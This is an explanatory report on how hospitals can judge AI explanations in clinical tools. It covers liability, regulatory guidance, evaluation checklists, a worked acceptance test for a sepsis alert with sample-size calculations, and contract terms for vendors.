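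Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, described to jurors a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, nearly three-quarters of jurors sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with about half if the AI had also missed it. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms brought the share down to about half. The effect was smaller in the cancer case.

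Neither experiment tested explanations of individual outputs, and reading a short scenario is very different from sitting through a trial. But the second result suggests that validation data can protect a doctor who overrides an alert. If only about one in seven sepsis alerts is correct, a jury that knows this may be less likely to blame her for waiting.

#### Sharing liability with developers and hospitals

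Doctors' organisations want other parties to share liability. Under the American Medical Association's 2019 policy on AI, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. In the sepsis case, the developer would be liable for faults in the training data, the hospital for a badly chosen threshold, and the doctor for her examination of the patient. The policy also says that an organisation that requires doctors to use a system should be liable if the requirement stops them from reducing the risk.

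The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue software developers. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer of an opaque model could therefore have to rebut a presumption that the model was defective.

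### Professional guidance in the United Kingdom

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when they use AI and expects them to work within their competence. It doesn't require them to be able to explain an algorithm. But a doctor who doesn't know whether a tool suits her patient may be working outside her competence, so she has a reason to ask about the tool's purpose and limits.

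British doctors also have to give patients the information they need to make a decision, including any uncertainty about the diagnosis and the risks that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. If an AI's recommendation is the main reason for proposing an operation, a doctor probably cannot meet this duty without discussing how reliable the recommendation is. A patient may need to know that the tool's developer tested it on few people of his age, which he could not learn from a list of Shapley values.

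In 2024, the British, American and Canadian medical device regulators published joint transparency principles for manufacturers. The regulators want developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance clearly, but its logic only "when available".

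## What should a hospital ask to see before relying on explanations?

Clinicians may like an explanation that misrepresents the model or doesn't help them catch its mistakes. A hospital therefore needs evidence that explanations are both faithful to the model and useful to clinicians, and no single test provides both. According to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, no validated instrument measures both an explanation's faithfulness and its clinical relevance.

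### What researchers usually measure

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 studies in which people assessed explanations from a working AI model. Most participants had medical training, and many studies measured several things.

| What the study measured | Studies (of 82) |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation or the model | 33 |
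| Trust | 30 |
| How well people did the task | 23 |
| Confidence in their own decisions | 22 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Willingness to hand control to the system | 2 |

Only 23 of the 82 studies compared people's decisions with the right answer, fewer than the number that measured trust. Of the 33 that studied understanding, 17 relied entirely on participants' own reports. Only one study measured whether the explanation matched how the model reached its output, although researchers can also test that without users.

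About ten studies recorded how often people agreed with the system or changed their minds after seeing an explanation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call this "explanation power", the ability to make someone accept a prediction. A hospital should be wary of a high score, because an explanation that persuaded doctors to accept false sepsis alerts would also score highly.

Many studies were also small. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those acknowledged this as a limitation. If a vendor cites a study of its explanations, the hospital should ask how many times a clinician in that study received wrong advice.

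### A framework for medical imaging

In June 2025, Lago and colleagues released their framework for testing explanations, which a journal published in January 2026. They apply its four criteria in the order shown. Their worked example compares two methods related to Grad-CAM on a network that detects breast lesions.

| Criterion | What it measures | Result in the breast example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar images get similar explanations | Both methods' maps changed noticeably with X-ray dose and rotation |
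| Plausibility | How well the map overlaps the lesion | Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Whether the map reflects how the model works | Ablation CAM did better again |
| Usefulness | Whether clinicians do the task better or faster | No test |

Lago and colleagues tested a network on synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a single lesion. Because the images were synthetic, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could simulate imaging the same breast at several radiation doses, which would be unethical to do with a patient. The network had been trained on 7 mm lesions, so they used 5 mm ones in the test to make it less accurate.

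Eigen CAM highlights the dominant patterns inside the network, whether or not they affect the prediction. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and records how the prediction changes, which may be why it did better on fidelity.

Lago and colleagues also propose a scorecard to accompany each product. It lists the explanation method and software version, the intended reader and task, the cases in which the method is known to fail, and the results on the four criteria. A hospital can ask any vendor to fill one in. The framework sets no pass marks, so the vendor should state its own and show that it chose them before running the tests. The framework is not FDA policy, and a product can reach the market without a scorecard.

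The usefulness criterion is too loose. An explanation meets it if clinicians finish sooner, but doctors also finish sooner when they stop checking the advice. A vendor that reports time savings should report them separately for correct and incorrect advice.

### Two checklists and what they would catch

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 14-item checklist covering an explanation's purpose, its clinical value, its technical quality and what it shows about the model. Clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales, for example from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant". Developers report how certain the explanations are, how far different methods agree, and whether the main factors differ between correct and incorrect predictions.

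The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers the whole system rather than its explanations. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they first try a system on real patients. A group of 151 experts from 18 countries helped develop the guideline.

| Problem with the sepsis alert | Would CLIX-M catch it? | Would DECIDE-AI catch it? |
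|---|---|---|
| Two explanation methods rank the factors differently | Yes | No |
| The list contains factors a doctor can't act on | Yes | Only if users complain |
| The software treats a missing lactate result as normal | Probably not | Yes, if researchers report how it handles missing data |
| The vendor changed the model during the study | No | Yes |
| Doctors accept false alarms | No | Partly, through reports of agreement and errors |
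| The list omits the input that drove the score | No | No |

Neither checklist would reliably catch the last problem. CLIX-M's "correctness" item compares explanations with a medical ground truth, such as a radiologist's outline, so it measures plausibility.

In CLIX-M, Brankovic and colleagues recommend that screens for clinicians show only highly relevant factors that clinicians can act on, with others as optional context. This keeps the list short but could hide a fault. If the hour of the blood test drove the sepsis score, the screen would leave it out, and the doctor would think the score rested on lactate.

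Developers may also claim too much based on the checklist. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations* describes a model that predicts blood sugar in people with diabetes. Clinicians reviewed its decision paths, and the researchers compared its thresholds with the medical literature. The researchers concluded that the patterns reflect real mechanisms rather than coincidental correlations, and that this satisfies CLIX-M's requirement for plausibility. The review may well show that the patterns are plausible, but clinicians' agreement can't establish a mechanism. Brankovic and colleagues describe their checklist as provisional and plan to refine it with a wider group of experts.

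DECIDE-AI has no item on interpretability. The experts discussed one at length but left it out because interpretability had no accepted measure and some of them doubted that it affected a system's clinical value. They left out trust for a similar reason. The guideline also makes comparison groups optional, so a study can follow it fully without comparing doctors who see explanations with doctors who don't. Vasey and colleagues warn that following the guideline doesn't show that a study was well designed.

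### An acceptance test for the sepsis alert

A hospital that wants doctors to rely on the list of factors under its sepsis alert will probably have to test the list itself, or see results from a similar hospital.

The hospital should first decide whether it needs the list. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a guideline from 117 experts in 50 countries, includes explainability among its six principles. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* notes that the guideline leaves explainability optional but recommends discussing the need for it before building the model. A hospital buying a finished product can have the same discussion before signing the contract. For this alert, the committee might write: "The list should help a ward doctor recognise a wrong score within five minutes, without making her dismiss correct ones." A list meant for investigators would need a different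 test.

#### Faithfulness on local data

The hospital's engineers could rerun the model with altered inputs on 200 recent alerts from its own wards. For each alert, they would replace the top factor on the list with a typical value and record the change in the score. They would then do the same for every input the list leaves out, changing closely related measurements such as lactate and bicarbonate together. With 55 inputs, this would take roughly 10,000 runs, which is quick for a model of this kind.

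The committee sets a pass mark before the engineers start. It might allow an unlisted input to outweigh the top listed one in no more than 10 of the 200 alerts. This number is a judgement, since the field has no agreed standard. The engineers should also report the results separately for patients with missing tests and for alerts at night, when the hour of the blood test might matter most.

If the list fails, the hospital can stop there and save its doctors' time. Unlike Lago and colleagues' sequence, this one doesn't screen for plausibility first.

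#### Doctors with and without the list

The next step is to find out whether the list helps. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, recommends comparing clinicians who see explanations with clinicians who see only the model's output. Here, doctors should be randomly assigned to see either the risk score alone or the score with the list.

The cases should come from a period when the system calculated scores without displaying them, so the alert could not have changed anyone's treatment. Senior doctors who have not seen the scores then read the later records and decide which patients had sepsis. In the test, each participating doctor gets the information available at the time and decides whether to treat, under a time limit like the one on the ward.

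The hospital counts two results: how often doctors follow correct advice, and how often they override wrong advice. Suppose doctors without the list override 40% of wrong advice, and the hospital hopes the list will raise this to 60%. The number of judgements of wrong advice that each group needs is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.24+0.24)}{0.2^2} \approx 94.1$$

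which rounds up to 95. Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two override rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A smaller improvement needs a much larger test. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, each group would have to make 385 such judgements.

#### Why the test needs extra errors

By the earlier figures, this alert raises 98 false alarms and misses four cases per 1,000 ward patients, so it is wrong for about one patient in ten. If the hospital picked patients at random, each group would have to judge about 950 cases to see 95 wrong scores.

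The true number is higher, because one doctor's judgements resemble each other. A sceptical doctor may override nearly everything, so ten judgements from her tell the hospital less than one judgement from each of ten doctors. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of wrong scores that each doctor judges and *ρ* measures how alike one doctor's judgements are, from 0 to 1. With ten wrong scores per doctor and a *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 181 judgements of wrong advice, or 19 doctors. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and a small pilot could replace it with an estimate.

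The hospital can make this manageable by deliberately including more errors than the ward would produce.

| For each group | Random cases | Enriched cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with wrong advice | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3 |
| Cases per doctor | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong scores per doctor | 10 | 10 |
| Doctors | 19 | 19 |
| Time per doctor, at five minutes a case | Over 8 hours | 2.5 hours |

Enrichment also lets the hospital include enough missed cases. A random sample of 950 patients would contain about four missed cases, so the result would depend almost entirely on false alarms, although a missed case of sepsis can do more harm. To measure each kind of error separately, the hospital needs the full number of judgements for each. It should also draw the errors from a large pool, since a result based on the same ten patients may not apply to others.

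Doctors who meet many errors in the enriched test may become more suspicious than they would be on the ward, so their override rates may not carry over. The comparison between the two groups is still fair, because both see the same mix.

To estimate the effect on the ward, the hospital has to weight each kind of case by how often it occurs there. Suppose the list raises overrides of wrong advice from 40% to 60%, but doctors now follow 88% of correct advice instead of 90%. If the system is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises only from 85% to 85.2%. A slightly larger fall in the use of correct advice would cancel the benefit.

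A test of this size would probably miss such a fall. With 20 correct scores per doctor and the same *ρ*, it could reliably detect only a drop from 90% to about 77% or lower. The committee should therefore look at the range of results compatible with the data, not just at whether a difference was significant.

### What to put in the purchase contract

The hospital can't run these tests unless the vendor allows them. Contract advice is often too general to help. For example, Foley & Lardner's *5 Key Contracting Considerations for Digital Health Companies Working with AI Vendors* tells buyers to "require transparency and explainability of AI processes", and a vendor could meet that requirement by adding any SHAP chart. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* reports that most AI vendors explicitly refuse to guarantee the accuracy of their outputs. The hospital will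 get better results by making specific requests.

| Contract term | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Permission to rerun the model with altered inputs | The faithfulness test depends on it |
| The explanation method, its version, its comparison group and any rule that hides factors | Each can change what the doctor sees |
| The vendor's own test results, with correct and wrong advice separate | An average can hide a loss of judgement |
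| A setting that turns off the list and keeps the alert | One group in the test needs it, and so does a hospital whose list fails |
| Notice of every change, with time to retest | An update can invalidate earlier results |
| Old versions in working order, and stored scores and explanations | Investigators need them |
| Freedom to share test results with other hospitals | Others can avoid repeating the work |
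| A right to withhold payment or leave if the product fails | The test has no force otherwise |

American hospitals should also ask for the information that federal model card rules will soon stop requiring. If the product runs on another company's model, the notice of changes should cover that model too. An article in the National Law Review recommends making the vendor responsible for its subcontractors, because the vendor is in the best position to check their work.

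Buyers can draw on existing guides and templates. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes sample contract language, questions for vendors and an appendix on validation. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists public templates from Australia, the EU and elsewhere. The EU template for high-risk systems requires suppliers to disclose detailed performance figures, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

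### What to recheck after an update

*Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often stop a model from learning once hospitals start using it, to avoid needing new approval. Recent FDA guidance may let developers make planned changes without returning to the agency each time. Hospitals could then receive new versions more often and would have to notice any problems themselves.

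A hospital can prepare by saving a fixed set of past cases, perhaps the 200 alerts from its faithfulness test, and running each new version on them. What it does next depends on what changed:

- If the vendor changed only the explanation software or the comparison group, the scores should stay the same. The engineers repeat the faithfulness test and warn doctors if familiar factors have moved up or down the list.
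- If the vendor retrained the model, the hospital first checks its accuracy on recent local patients, including the groups it handled badly before, and then repeats the faithfulness test. New explanations are not a fault in themselves.
- If the new model makes different kinds of mistakes, or the screen looks different, the earlier results from doctors may no longer apply. The hospital should repeat that part of the test, at least on a small scale.

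The hospital should also repeat these checks after relevant changes of its own, such as a new laboratory analyser.

### What small hospitals can do

Few small hospitals can spare 38 doctors for an afternoon, but eight hospitals using the same product could supply five each. Raz and colleagues propose shared data registries through which vendors, hospitals, patient groups and independent auditors would monitor systems together. Results on how doctors read a list should transfer fairly well between similar hospitals, but error rates are less transferable, so each hospital still needs to compare the alert's scores with its own patients' diagnoses.

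A small hospital can also run the faithfulness test on 50 alerts if the vendor supplies a tool for altering inputs. It can then ask five doctors to talk through several cases aloud, including some where the score is wrong. If one doctor in three would misread the list in a particular way, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will. When there are only a handful of participants, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues prefer a thorough study of this kind to a statistical comparison. This kind of study can expose a confusing display, but it can't show that the list improves decisions.

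Before asking to see any of this, the hospital has to know which AI tools it has. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors.

If a hospital cannot get any evidence about the explanations, it can still use an alert whose error rates it has checked. But it should turn the explanations off, or tell doctors that they are untested and should not be a reason to follow or dismiss an alert.
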